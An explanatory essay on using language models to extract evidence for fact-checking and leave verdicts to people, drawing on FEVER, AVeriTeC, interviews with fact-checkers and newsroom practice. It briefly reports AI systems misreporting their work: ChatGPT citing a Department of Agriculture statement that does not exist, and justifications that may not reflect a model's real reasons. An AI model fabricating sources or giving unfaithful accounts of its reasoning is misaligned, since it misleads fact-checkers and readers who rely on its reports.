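# Using language models to gather evidence, not give verdicts, in fact-checking

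## What is the difference between extracting evidence and giving a verdict?

Fact-checking means finding out whether a public statement is true. Publishers check their own articles before printing them, and specialised organisations, such as PolitiFact in the United States and Full Fact in Britain, check what politicians and other people have already said. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that checking a single claim can take several hours or even days. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to automate some or all of this work, now usually with a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to process documents and write about them.

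Fact-checkers can ask a language model for a verdict, such as "this claim is false", or for evidence they can use to reach their own verdict. That evidence consists of the documents that bear on the claim, the relevant passages in them, and an explanation of how they fit together.

### The steps of a fact-check

In most fact-checks, somebody picks a claim worth checking, looks for evidence, decides what the evidence shows and writes up the result. Guo and colleagues give the example of Donald Trump's claim in a September 2020 presidential debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had "brought back nothing". PolitiFact found a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and a gain of 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. It thought this was the fairest starting point if the pandemic losses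 under Trump were also left out. It rated the claim false.

The job figures are evidence, but somebody had to choose where to start counting. A reader who would rather start from Obama's first day in office could accept every number and still dispute the comparison.

Searching for evidence has its own routine. PolitiFact advises its readers to go through earlier fact-checks, then run a basic web search, and then an advanced one, since a simple search often misses the best information on obscure topics. Newsrooms don't always separate this search from the verdict that follows. *Report on the user needs of fact-checkers* (Dierickx, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2022) lists the newsroom's tasks as monitoring the media, detecting claims, checking them and publishing, so "checking" covers both finding evidence and judging the claim.

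Anyone who wants to program the process has to pull them apart. Vlachos and Riedel (2014), in *Fact Checking*, defined the task as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context, and proposed four stages:

1. Extract the statements to check.
2. Construct appropriate questions about them.
3. Obtain the answers from relevant sources.
4. Reach a verdict using these answers.

One example is a claim by George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, that real household disposable income was rising. It had risen in the latest quarter and in the latest full calendar year, but had fallen over the latest two quarters taken together and over the latest four compared with the four before. The fact-checkers at Channel 4, a British broadcaster, reached a verdict that Vlachos and Riedel recorded as "half true".

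Vlachos and Riedel thought that users would trust a verdict only if an analysis came with it. They still reduced the task to predicting a verdict label, because a computer can score a label automatically, while the correct analysis of a statement is hard to define. They also mentioned that a system that only returned the relevant sources could be very helpful to journalists and critical readers.

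### The vocabulary, on one small example

Suppose a town councillor says at a meeting in March 2026 that the public library's opening hours have fallen by a third since 2020. The *claim* is that statement together with its speaker, date and context. Without the context, nobody could check it, because "the public library" could be any library. *Evidence extraction* means finding relevant sources and marking the exact passages that bear on the claim. In this example, those are the line in the 2020 timetable that gives 48 hours a week and the line in the current one that gives 36. The *verdict* is the final judgement, either a label ("refuted") or a sentence ("the hours fell, but by less than that"). The *justification* explains in writing how the evidence bears on the claim, which here means explaining that going from 48 hours to 36 is a drop of a quarter.

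The timetables are *primary sources*, the original records. A local newspaper article about the cuts is a *secondary source*, which reports, summarises or interprets those records and may get them wrong. The *evidence record* is everything a system gives to whoever judges the claim. It contains the searches, the sources, the quoted passages and notes on any gaps, such as a 2021 timetable that the system couldn't find.

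A justification is *grounded* if the passage it cites supports each of its statements. "The library opened 48 hours a week in 2020" is grounded if the cited timetable gives that figure, but not if the cited page lists only the Saturday hours. A justification is *faithful* if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the model's output. It can be grounded without being faithful. For example, a model could quote the timetable accurately but label a politician's claim about the hours "refuted" only because most politicians' claims in its training data had that label.

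*Parametric knowledge* is what a model has retained from training, as opposed to what it reads in the supplied sources. If the model outputs "48 hours" with no timetable to read, the number comes from parametric knowledge and may be out of date. *Abstention* means declining to give a verdict because the evidence does not settle the claim, which is the right choice if the 2020 timetable can't be found. *Overreliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as when a reader accepts an incorrect "supported" label without clicking through to the two timetables.

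### How the datasets brought evidence in

Researchers trained models to predict verdicts before they trained them to extract evidence. In 2017 the computer scientist William Yang Wang assembled about 12,800 claims from PolitiFact and trained models to predict their ratings. The models used the wording of the claim and some facts about the speaker. As Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues objected in *FEVER* (2018), the models had no sources to check the claim against. They also returned no evidence for their labels.

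FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) is a dataset of 185,445 claims. Annotators wrote the claims by taking sentences from Wikipedia and altering many of them, for example by negating a sentence or replacing one person with another. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info", and for supported and refuted claims they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. The claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA needs sentences from two pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that gives the county's population rank.

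A system tested on FEVER gets credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returns the right sentences. Thorne and colleagues' own system scored 31.87% under this rule and 50.91% when they ignored the evidence. So more than a third of its correct labels came without the correct evidence, and scoring by label alone would have hidden that. (Guessing among the three labels would give about 33% on the looser measure.)

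FEVER's claims were artificial, though, and all its evidence came from Wikipedia. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023), in *AVeriTeC*, moved to 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, with evidence from the open web. Annotators turned each investigation into questions and answers, much as Vlachos and Riedel had proposed, and gave a source for every answer they found. AVeriTeC has four verdicts:

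- **Supported**: the evidence backs the claim.
- **Refuted**: the evidence contradicts it. "Poland has had no terror attacks" falls here, because the evidence shows some after 2015.
- **Not enough evidence**: the evidence leaves the matter open. The annotators found no nationwide curfew in Kenya between independence and the Covid-19 pandemic, but an earlier one might simply have left no trace online.
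- **Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking**: sources disagree, or the claim is technically true and still misleads, like "Alice has never lost an election" when Alice has only ever run unopposed.

The labels don't include the words "true" and "false". Guo and colleagues recommend avoiding these words because most systems don't assess the evidence itself, and a poor source can support a false claim.

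AVeriTeC's annotation process also gave the two jobs to different people. One annotator collected the evidence and chose a provisional verdict. Another saw only the claim and the question-answer pairs, without the original article, and gave a verdict based on them. If the two disagreed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if the verdicts still differed, the team discarded the claim. Roughly a quarter of the claims in the finished dataset needed the second round, so a trained annotator reading the evidence often reached a different verdict from the trained annotator who had collected it.

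Some of that disagreement has nothing to do with the search. "Shakira is Canadian" appears as an example in both projects. For FEVER, a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer is not enough to refute the claim, because people can hold two citizenships, so the annotator should choose "not enough info". For AVeriTeC, the annotator may choose "refuted" because she was born in Colombia, holds Colombian citizenship and lives in Spain, and no link to Canada turns up despite how much people have written about her. The AVeriTeC annotator has more evidence, but the two projects also differ over how far a reader may treat a lack of evidence for a claim as a reason to reject it, and more searching would not settle that difference.

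Later competitions have kept FEVER's principle that a verdict earns credit only with adequate evidence. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best system in the 2025 contest scored 33.17%. Entrants had to run freely downloadable models on a single graphics processor and average no more than a minute per claim. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extended the format to claims that include pictures, and asked for a web address with each piece of evidence as well as a written justification. The winner scored 54.55%, against 11.36% for the organisers' baseline. The claims and rules differ too much to compare the two contests' scores. Both contests also supplied a prepared collection of documents that was certain to include the annotators'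 own sources, which a search of the open web might not find. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) makes a related criticism of FEVER, AVeriTeC and similar benchmarks, that none of them tests verification when the evidence is degraded.

### Right verdict, wrong evidence, and the reverse

Schlichtkrull and colleagues also tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT on AVeriTeC, without a search tool. One claim was that a cup of dandelion greens has 535% of the recommended daily vitamin K and 112% of the vitamin A. ChatGPT correctly judged the claim "supported", but the evidence it gave was a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. The annotators had needed several sourced answers and a calculation to reach the same verdict.

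What a model learned in training can help it reach correct verdicts without evidence, though perhaps less than the scores suggest. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, at 53.2% correct verdicts on AVeriTeC's development claims without evidence, and a system using the same model with retrieved evidence at 72.4%. But 61% of those claims are labelled "refuted", so a program that always answered "refuted" would have scored higher than GPT-4o without evidence.

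A system can also retrieve the right evidence and still give the wrong verdict. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, ran a small open model on a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The system retrieved a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The model's written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but its verdict field read "supported". An automatic check found no supporting passage for that label and changed it to "not enough information". The retrieved sentence alone would have given a reader enough to judge the claim.

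This error happened repeatedly. In the tests where evidence was easy to find, the simplest version of the system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. Finding evidence is also difficult, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when the system had to search the full document collections. A single accuracy figure combines errors in finding evidence with errors in judging it.

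### Who does what

Several ways of dividing the work fall between returning only a label and returning only documents. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, presented the first study of generating the explanation automatically, and trained one model to produce it together with the label. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, describe a use they call "gather and present evidence", in which a model finds evidence for or against a claim, shows it to a person and may add text on how it relates to the claim. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a "Tribunal", in which models propose and audit quotations, and a fixed rule in the code turns those that pass into a verdict or an abstention.

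| What the model produces | Who or what settles the verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A label | The model | Wang's 2017 classifiers |
| A label with an explanation | The model | The joint model of Atanasova and colleagues |
| Evidence and a justification, without a label | Each reader | "Gather and present evidence" in Schlichtkrull and colleagues |
| Evidence for a separate judge | A person, a crowd or a fixed rule | The Tribunal of Pavlíček and colleagues (fixed rule) |

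The second and third rows are harder to separate than they look, because a justification that ends "a drop of a quarter, not a third" is effectively a verdict. But Guo and colleagues call retrieved evidence on its own "a rather weak baseline" for a justification, because it doesn't show how anyone gets from the passages to a conclusion.

Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos examined the introductions of 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and related tasks, recording who was meant to use each system, how, and for what purpose. Among the papers that sought to replace professional fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification, in which a model assigns labels, and only 31% included evidence retrieval. They call this a mismatch, since good fact-checks consist mainly of finding and explaining evidence.

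Some of the 81% also retrieved evidence. A paper could count under both headings, and the two figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% of the group must have done both. The share that classified claims without retrieving evidence is therefore between 50% and 69%. The group is also small, since only 22 of the 100 papers aim for full automation. The count is based on introductions and abstracts, so it would miss a system that retrieved evidence if those sections didn't mention it.

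The sample ends in 2021, before ChatGPT. Over the years it covers, the share of papers that proposed giving users only a label was already falling, while more papers proposed finding claims for people to check, supplying people with evidence, or replacing fact-checkers entirely.

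## Why would leaving the verdict to someone else make fact-checking more transparent?

If a fact-checking system returns only the word "refuted", its users can either believe it or do the research themselves. The case for having a language model stop at the evidence begins with that problem. It has four premises:

1. A reader can check a quotation by opening its source, but can check a bare label only by repeating the fact-check.
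2. When finding the evidence and judging it are separate steps, people can see which step went wrong.
3. A verdict depends on choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as what the claim means, which missing context matters and how wrong a statement has to be before it counts as false.
4. Someone should answer for those choices, and a language model can't.

The conclusion is that the model should present the evidence it gathers, and the verdict should come from a person or institution that can defend it. Some of the premises support only a weaker conclusion.

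### Checking a quotation

If a model says only that the councillor's claim that the library's hours had fallen by a third is "refuted", a reader who wants to check has to find the 2020 and current timetables and work out the difference. Given the relevant line from each timetable, with links, the reader can confirm both lines in a minute or two without trusting the model. The same check would have caught the source that ChatGPT invented for the dandelion greens.

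But opening a source doesn't show the reader what the system left out. Suppose the council had restored six hours a week in February and announced this in a notice the system never found. Both quotations would be accurate, but the conclusion would be wrong. To discover that, the reader would have to search again, which is the work the quotations were meant to save. When there is too little evidence for any verdict, there may be no passage to quote, and the reader can check only the list of searches.

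The argument also has a gap, because a model could print "refuted" above both timetable lines and the reader could check them just as easily. The ease of checking quotations is therefore a reason to supply evidence every time, but it justifies leaving out the label only if the label stops people from looking at the evidence. Researchers can find that out only by testing readers.

### Finding the step that failed

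Pavlíček and colleagues' Labor Day example shows why a record of the steps helps. Someone who saw only the final label, "not enough information", would probably have blamed the search, even though the search had worked.

Newsrooms review their own work step by step for the same reason. At Pagella Politica, an Italian fact-checking organisation, at least two colleagues review each article independently and go through ten checks, according to its editor-in-chief, Carlo Canepa (2026), in *The editorial process*. They confirm that the links work, that the author rounded the figures correctly, that no quotation has lost its context and that the conclusions follow from the data. Because these checks are separate, a reviewer can tell the author that the figures are right but the conclusions don't follow from them.

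But a record of the steps is enough to trace an error, and one model can produce the whole record, including the verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues traced the error even though their system gave verdicts.

Using a separate judge can also reveal disagreement. AVeriTeC's organisers would not have seen how often annotators disagreed if the same person had gathered the evidence and given the verdict on each claim. How someone interprets a claim also affects what they search for, so a mistake about its meaning can look like a mistake in the search. For example, somebody who takes "opening hours" to mean hours with a librarian on duty will look for different documents.

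### The choices inside a verdict

Fact-checkers constantly choose how to interpret claims, and some disclose those choices in print. In November 2026 Matteo Renzi, who leads the Italian party Italia Viva, said on television that poverty was growing to record levels. Becchi (2026) checked this for Pagella Politica in *Che cosa torna e cosa no nell'intervista di Renzi*. Italy's statistics office put absolute poverty at 9.8% of the population in 2024 and 9.3% in 2025, and described it as stable. Renzi hadn't specified which kind of poverty he meant, so Becchi also checked relative poverty, which covers households that spend much less than the national average. That was stable too. Becchi called Renzi imprecise because absolute poverty is historically high but isn't growing.

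The choice made no difference there, because both measures pointed the same way. It matters more for the claim in Renzi's latest book that Greece has a better ratio of public debt to GDP than Italy in 2026. In *Il fact-checking del libro di Renzi sul governo Meloni*, Gonzato and Maccario (2026) cite the European Commission's spring forecast of 140.7% for Greece and 138.5% for Italy, so Greece's ratio is slightly worse. They conclude that Renzi was exaggerating, because forecasts differ from source to source. A fact-checker who had looked only at the Commission's figures could have called the claim false.

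Fact-checkers can disagree about the threshold between ratings even when they agree on the facts. In the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs*, an article from Donald Trump's first presidency, the PolitiFact reporter Jon Greenberg describes a dispute over a Trump claim about polling numbers. The Washington office leaned towards "Mostly False". An editor in Florida argued for "Mostly True" because the number was wrong but not ludicrously wrong, and didn't push people in the wrong direction. The editor also cited PolitiFact's past rulings, and the Florida view prevailed.

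PolitiFact's definitions don't obviously settle that case. According to Canepa, a "Mostly True" statement is accurate but needs clarification, and a "Mostly False" statement contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts. A number that is somewhat wrong doesn't fit either definition very well. The editors had to decide what mattered about the error, and they couldn't have settled that with more polling data.

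There is good evidence that verdicts involve choices, but returning only evidence can involve them too. Fetching only the absolute poverty figures, for example, would have fixed one interpretation of Renzi's claim before any judge saw it. A model could copy Becchi's approach of reporting both measures and explaining why.

### Who answers for the choices

PolitiFact's editors can explain to a politician who complains why they changed a rating, because a panel of three journalists reviews each rating before publication and compares it with earlier rulings. A language model can also give reasons when asked, but it has no reputation or job to lose if they are bad, and they may not be the reasons that produced its answer.

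A fair objection to the fourth premise is that a publisher could answer for a model's verdicts as an employer answers for its staff. Readers would complain to the newspaper that printed the labels. But its editor would then have to explain why a claim was "mostly false" and not "half true". An editor who had only the label would have to redo the fact-check or repeat that the model produced it. To answer properly, someone needs to have examined the evidence and formed a view, though that person could also have seen the model's suggested verdict.

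### Grounds, process and standard

Transparency can mean being open about the grounds for a conclusion, the process that led to it, or the standard used to judge the evidence. Leaving the verdict to someone else affects each of these differently.

| What people can see | In the library example | What separating the verdict does |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds: the evidence for the conclusion | The lines giving 48 and 36 hours | Exposes them, because the judge needs them in order to decide |
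| Process: the steps from claim to conclusion | The searches, the documents rejected, the reviews | Exposes the handover, and the rest only if the system keeps a log |
| Standard: the rule for turning evidence into a verdict | Whether a fall of a quarter makes "a third" false or nearly right | Leaves it hidden unless the judge states it |

The gain is clearest for the grounds. A model that also gives the verdict may have drawn on its parametric knowledge, and the sources it lists may have had little to do with its answer. A separate judge who works from the evidence record needs enough in it to reach a conclusion, and readers can look at the same material. (A human judge has background knowledge too, of course, and may use it without noticing.)

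The argument's weak point is that leaving the verdict to someone else does not by itself make the standard for judging a claim visible. Anyone can read the rules that lead FEVER and AVeriTeC to different labels for "Shakira is Canadian". If readers each judge the library claim privately, they apply standards that nobody has written down. The fixed rule in Pavlíček and colleagues' Tribunal is far more visible than those private standards, even though a machine applies it. For the standard to be visible, the judge, whether a person or a program, has to publish it.

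### What fact-checkers already promise

Fact-checking organisations had committed to showing their evidence before language models were available to help them. Many have signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, part of the Poynter Institute, an American journalism institute. In all, 141 organisations in 71 countries replied to the network's February survey (International Fact-Checking Network, 2026). They made up 77.5% of its signatories, which implies a total of about 182.

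The network's text, *The commitments of the Code of Principles*, contains five principles, and independent assessors judge applicants against 31 criteria. Under the principle on sources, signatories promise to "provide all sources in enough detail that readers can replicate their work", though they may withhold details that would endanger a source. They also have to link to online sources, disclose a source's relevant interests, and check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant. They should use primary sources where suitable ones exist.

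Another principle, on methodology, requires signatories to publish an account of how they select, research and write their fact-checks. In each fact-check, they must set out the relevant evidence that appears to support the claim and any that appears to undermine it. They must then assess the evidence on its merits, applying the same standards whoever made the claim.

These commitments cover the grounds for a verdict thoroughly and the process of reaching it in more general terms. The network asks for a consistent standard, but it neither requires nor forbids a rating scale, and it has no specific criterion about publishing the threshold between one verdict and the next. An organisation also has to assess the evidence it quotes, so it could not meet the code by publishing quotations alone. The code therefore supports the demand for evidence much more than it supports withholding a judgement.

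Assessors enforce these requirements by sampling articles. In *Pagella Politica*, Attivissimo (2023) approved the Italian organisation's use of sources after reviewing a random selection of its articles from the previous year. He noted that the articles didn't often cite several sources for one claim, but accepted this because of the kind of claims and sources involved. For the replication criterion, he reports reviewing sources, which is a lighter test than repeating a whole fact-check.

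### What ten fact-checkers wanted from a machine

In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) asked fact-checkers what an automated tool would have to explain before they could use it. The researchers interviewed ten professionals from five continents in June and July 2024, for about an hour each. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations, and two were freelance investigative journalists who had previously worked for one. Each described a claim they had checked recently, how they had handled it and which tools they had used. The researchers coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into themes. No new themes appeared after the eighth interview.

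Nine of the ten mentioned replicability, meaning that someone else could repeat the fact-check. Nine mentioned verifiability, meaning that they could confirm a tool's output against its evidence. Only three mentioned faithfulness, but the conversations were loosely structured, so the other seven may still have thought it important.

The interviewees also disagreed about whether a tool's explanation has to match what happened inside it. Some would have accepted one that didn't, as long as it was easy to pass on to readers, but an American journalist worried that such a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". This disagreement matters less if the tool only supplies evidence, because a fact-checker can open a court document and read it regardless of how the model found it. If the tool also gives a verdict, a false account of its reasoning can hide flaws in that verdict.

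The fact-checkers distrusted automated verdicts because of bias, invented facts and a lack of cultural knowledge, and some thought the task was too complex. Greater accuracy might answer the complaint of a Ukrainian journalist, whose team had got wrong answers from ChatGPT about public figures. A Polish fact-checker made the more philosophical complaint that because AI is opaque, people have no justification for the beliefs they take from it. That complaint would still apply to a tool that was right nearly every time if it gave users no grounds they could inspect.

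Confidence scores didn't help much either. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" The fact-checker who had complained about warrant said that a bare score would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a tool that explained it was only 70% sure because its data came from a scientist with a record of retracted papers.

They wanted instead to see the searches and the sources. Eight of the ten said that an explanation must include the sources used. The American journalist said she would understand being told, for example, that the tool had searched all of a person's tweets from the past 12 months, then narrowed them down with certain keywords. One developer had supplied a 20-page academic paper about deep learning, which was no use to her. A Polish fact-checker avoided paid tools for recognising AI-generated material so that readers could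 repeat her checks with the same software.

In practice, some of them did rely on automated verdicts. Because they couldn't always spot a fake by eye, several used detectors that estimate whether a picture or video is AI-generated, often running the same file through more than one to compare the results. The same Polish fact-checker found it bizarre to fight misinformation with tools she had to take on trust.

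The interviews also suggest that human verdicts are not inherently transparent. Several fact-checkers struggled to explain how they reach a decision, and one spoke of "instinct". They admitted that their research can be chaotic, and that a published fact-check leaves out many of the steps and makes the route to the conclusion look tidier. So a human judge may not reveal the process any better than a model does. But the fact-checkers could offer evidence for others to inspect, and in some organisations colleagues had to agree before publication.

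The study had a small sample of ten people, recruited partly through the International Fact-Checking Network's mailing list and at a fact-checking conference. People who work under a code that requires replicable fact-checks will naturally mention replicability. The study is good evidence of what the profession expects, but weaker evidence that readers benefit. *Outsourcing, Augmenting, or Complicating* (Dierickx, Sirén-Heikel and Lindén, 2024) found similar caution about AI's accuracy and reliability among 17 professionals at four Nordic organisations, though they were open to using it alongside human work.

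### One word or a sentence

Fact-checkers disagree about how to express a verdict. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research group in the United States, counted 188 fact-checking outlets and found that 70% used rating scales, according to the Reynolds Journalism Institute's article. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", while Full Fact has none. In its *Frequently asked questions*, Full Fact calls ratings "reductive in certain contexts" and explains that a claim is often neither true nor false but missing vital context. It summarises the claim and its own conclusion at the top of each article, and links to its sources.

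Pagella Politica has used both methods. Canepa describes its five-rating scale, which includes "C'eri quasi", or "you were nearly there". This rating covers figures that are slightly wrong, as well as figures that are mostly right but come with a conclusion that distorts them. A reader who sees only the rating can't tell whether the politician got the number wrong or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

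A written verdict can judge parts of a claim separately, so readers can accept one half of the verdict and disagree with the other. For example, the politician Roberto Vannacci blamed the war in Ukraine largely on NATO's decisions. Gonzato (2026) gave Pagella Politica's verdict in a short paragraph near the top of *Vannacci è fuorviante sulle cause della guerra in Ucraina*. Pagella Politica accepted that there is some truth in dating the trouble between Russia and Ukraine to NATO's 2008 summit, but said it was misleading to claim that NATO and Ukraine rejected Vladimir Putin's ultimatums.

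But the difference is smaller in practice than in theory. Gonzato's headline calls Vannacci misleading, which is a one-word rating to anyone who reads only the headline. A written verdict can also be slanted in ways that a fixed scale doesn't allow. The Polish director whom Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred written verdicts because he wanted readers to remember why a claim was wrong, but he warned that a loaded verb could manipulate their emotions.

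Ratings are also useful because, unlike sentences, they are easy to tally. Lucas Graves, who wrote a book about political fact-checking, told the Reynolds Journalism Institute that ratings make it easy to track a speaker's record. Jim Drinkard, a former Associated Press editor, thought such tallies were misleading because fact-checkers examine a president's statements more than anyone else's, so they will record more false ones.

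Full Fact and Pagella Politica have stopped labelling claims but still give verdicts on them. Although Full Fact tells readers to make up their own minds, it also tells them what it thinks, so its practice is not a precedent for a system that returns only evidence and leaves readers to judge it alone.

### Objections

Many readers want an answer. Glenn Kessler, who ran the Washington Post's fact-checking column and rated claims with one to four Pinocchios, said news means "bottom line assessments". Canepa lists speed as an advantage of ratings and adds that choosing one forces the reporter to reach a definite conclusion. Bill Adair, the founder of PolitiFact, defended a "layered approach", with the rating on top for people in a hurry and the analysis below for everyone else.

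Layering answers the objection if someone other than the model supplies the top layer. A fact-checker can use the model's evidence to reach a verdict, then print the verdict first. The objection does hold against a system that sends raw evidence straight to the public. Adair thought some people do want the facts without a summary. He called them "Do-It-Yourselfers" and was planning research on how to serve them, but he treated them as one audience among several.

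Withholding a verdict can also make a settled question look open. Canepa advises fact-checkers to present both sides fairly, and gives an example sentence in which supporters of a policy expect new jobs while critics expect harm to small businesses. That format suits a forecast, but if a system used it to write that the councillor puts the cut at a third while the timetables suggest a quarter, the size of the cut would look like a matter of opinion when it can be worked out by subtraction.

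A system can guard against this by stating how much weight each source deserves. It could start with Canepa's questions: how close the source is to the matter, what expertise its producers have, how they collected the information, how open they are about their methods and whether they have a good track record. But a system that ranks the timetables above a newspaper report and shows the subtraction has in effect given the answer, so refusing to call a claim like the councillor's "wrong" protects nobody. Withholding a verdict makes more sense for Renzi's claim about Greek debt, where the answer depends on which forecast is chosen, or for claims that the evidence can't settle at all. A Nigerian journalist told Warren and colleagues that for such claims his organisation publishes all the facts and lets readers decide.

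The most practical objection to leaving the verdict to someone else is that readers and fact-checkers are short of time. A professional can spend days on one claim, while a reader on a phone may have a minute. Warren and colleagues cite a count of 439 independent fact-checking projects in 111 countries in May 2024, and note that the number fell that year. Canepa lists the effort of choosing a rating among the disadvantages of ratings, and newsrooms still have to make that effort if a model leaves the verdict to them.

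Links to sources can help even readers who never open them. One reader who does can report a mistake, and signatories of the network's code must openly correct errors when they get credible evidence of them. A wrong verdict of "refuted" with no sources is much harder to challenge, because the first person to doubt it has to do all the research. This benefit depends on somebody opening the links and on the organisation having enough staff to deal with what they find.

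## What must the model hand over so that a reader can check its work?

A reader who wants to check a model's work needs more than a list of links. One of the Polish fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed tells readers which website to open, which database to use and which page to turn to, so that they can "trace every step that we took". A model that hands over evidence has to leave the same kind of trail. It has eight jobs, and the evidence record keeps the result of each:

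1. Turn the claim into questions.
2. Search for answers and log the searches.
3. Retrieve the documents that look relevant.
4. Trace each report back to its origin.
5. Copy out the exact passages that bear on the questions.
6. Record the author, date and type of each source.
7. Note what is missing.
8. Write a justification in which every sentence cites a passage.

Since 2015, a picture has circulated online that appears to quote Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian professor, as writing that a windmill could spin until it breaks and "never generate as much energy as was invested in building it". *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) used the statement, without his name, in an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking. The system, which ran on a fairly small open model, received the claim with two short texts and predicted "False", with a certainty of 31%. The researchers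 withheld the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of them wouldn't affect the results. That made sense for the experiment, but it would leave anyone checking the answer in ordinary life with no author, date or link to start from.

### From the claim to the documents

The windmill claim contains several questions. Did Homer-Dixon write those words? What else was in the passage? Can a windmill fail to repay the energy that went into it? The last question has two readings. Because of the word "could", a single windmill that never repaid its energy would make the sentence true, but most people who see the picture will probably think it is about windmills in general. If the record lists its questions, a reader who understands the claim differently can see which one is missing.

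Models tend to miss certain questions. *EVICheck* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes questions, searches the web, analyses the results and gives its own verdict. Wang and colleagues noticed that, given a claim that one event had caused another, models checked whether both events had happened but neglected the link between them. Models also looked for official sources for statements that had no official record. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts to correct these habits.

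A log of the searches should contain the exact search terms, the tool, the date (because results change) and the documents that the model opened and rejected. Scientists who review a body of research already publish something similar. Das and Nandi (2025), in *Life cycle assessment of wind farm*, name the three databases they searched, some of their keywords and the years they covered, and report narrowing 16,100 documents to 36. They divide these into 20 on onshore wind power, 13 on offshore and 6 comparing the two, which adds up to 39. They may have counted a few papers twice, or one of the numbers may be wrong, but a reader can spot the discrepancy only because they published the breakdown. Even a perfect log won't reveal contrary evidence that nobody looked for.

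### Which source is primary?

Fact-checkers look for primary sources first. Those interviewed by Warren and colleagues wanted court documents, official statements, or the person who seemed to have started the claim. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". The director of a Polish organisation preferred data as raw as possible, though he also checked whether a dataset covered the right period and whether anyone had criticised its methods.

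But a document is only primary for a particular question. The windmill claim needs a different one each time:

| Question | Primary source |
|---|---|
| Did the quotation circulate under Homer-Dixon's name? | The picture itself |
| Who wrote the words, and in what context? | The book they come from |
| Does Homer-Dixon stand by them? | His own statement |
| How long does a wind farm take to repay its energy? | A study of a particular wind farm |

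The book is the best possible source for the second question but a poor one for the fourth, because all it has there is one writer's estimate from 2009. The picture has no information about energy, but it is the most direct evidence of what people were sharing.

*Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (Hüsünbeyi, Mouilleron and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to 5,170 French and 3,555 German claims. Language models sorted the evidence in published fact-checks into six types by its role: expert testimony, statistics, official records, media records, multimedia and eyewitness accounts. A news article counts as a media record when it is used to prove that somebody published or spread a claim, but if a fact-checker cites a doctor's opinion from the same article, that opinion counts as expert testimony.

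Automated systems mostly use Wikipedia, news articles and existing fact-checks. Warren and colleagues say this is partly because primary sources, which may be recordings or images, are hard to process. They also point out that most systems use ordinary search engines, which return pages relevant to the query, whether or not those pages can settle the claim. This favours secondary sources. The phrase "a fall of a third" doesn't appear in the library timetables, so a search for the councillor's words would probably turn up the newspaper article about the cuts first. Even the dataset by Hüsünbeyi and colleagues takes its evidence from fact-checkers' articles rather than directly from the records those articles cite.

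A record needs secondary sources as well as primary ones, because someone has to explain what a raw dataset measures, and a person's own statement may be self-serving. Secondary sources also bring together information that no single primary source contains. Snopes, an American fact-checking site, traced the windmill picture to an August 2015 post in a Google+ group that calls climate change a hoax. Das and Nandi collect results from dozens of wind farms, which makes it harder to mistake one unusual farm for a typical one. A model should therefore use secondary sources to find and interpret the primary ones, and label them as secondary.

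### Five reports or one?

Tracing reports to their origin matters because copies of one report can look like independent confirmation. Suppose, for example, that the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1, and that a supporting report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by three.

| What the model found | Calculation | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
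|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent reports | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 243 to 1 | 99.6% |
| Five copies of one report | 1 × 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The four extra copies add no evidence, since they would have appeared whether or not the first report was right. Real cases often fall somewhere between copying and independent reporting. For example, an editor who calls the original source before reprinting a story has done some independent checking. If two of the five reporters had worked independently and the other three had copied, the odds would be 9 to 1.

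A search for the windmill quotation soon turns up three pages that agree about it: one by Snopes, Homer-Dixon's own post of May 2018, and a PolitiFact article by Putterman (2019), *No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate' the energy*. The pages overlap heavily, since Putterman lists the other two among her sources, Snopes quotes Homer-Dixon's post, and all three reprint the same passage from a book.

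Small differences in wording can help readers work out who copied whom. Homer-Dixon's and Putterman's versions of the passage both begin by saying that the concept of net energy "must also be applied" to renewable sources, while the Snopes version omits "also". So Putterman probably didn't take the passage from Snopes, but she could have taken it from Homer-Dixon's post or straight from the book, because an accurate copy of either would read the same. A model could make this comparison automatically, and it should at least group pages that cite one another, so that readers don't count them as separate confirmations.

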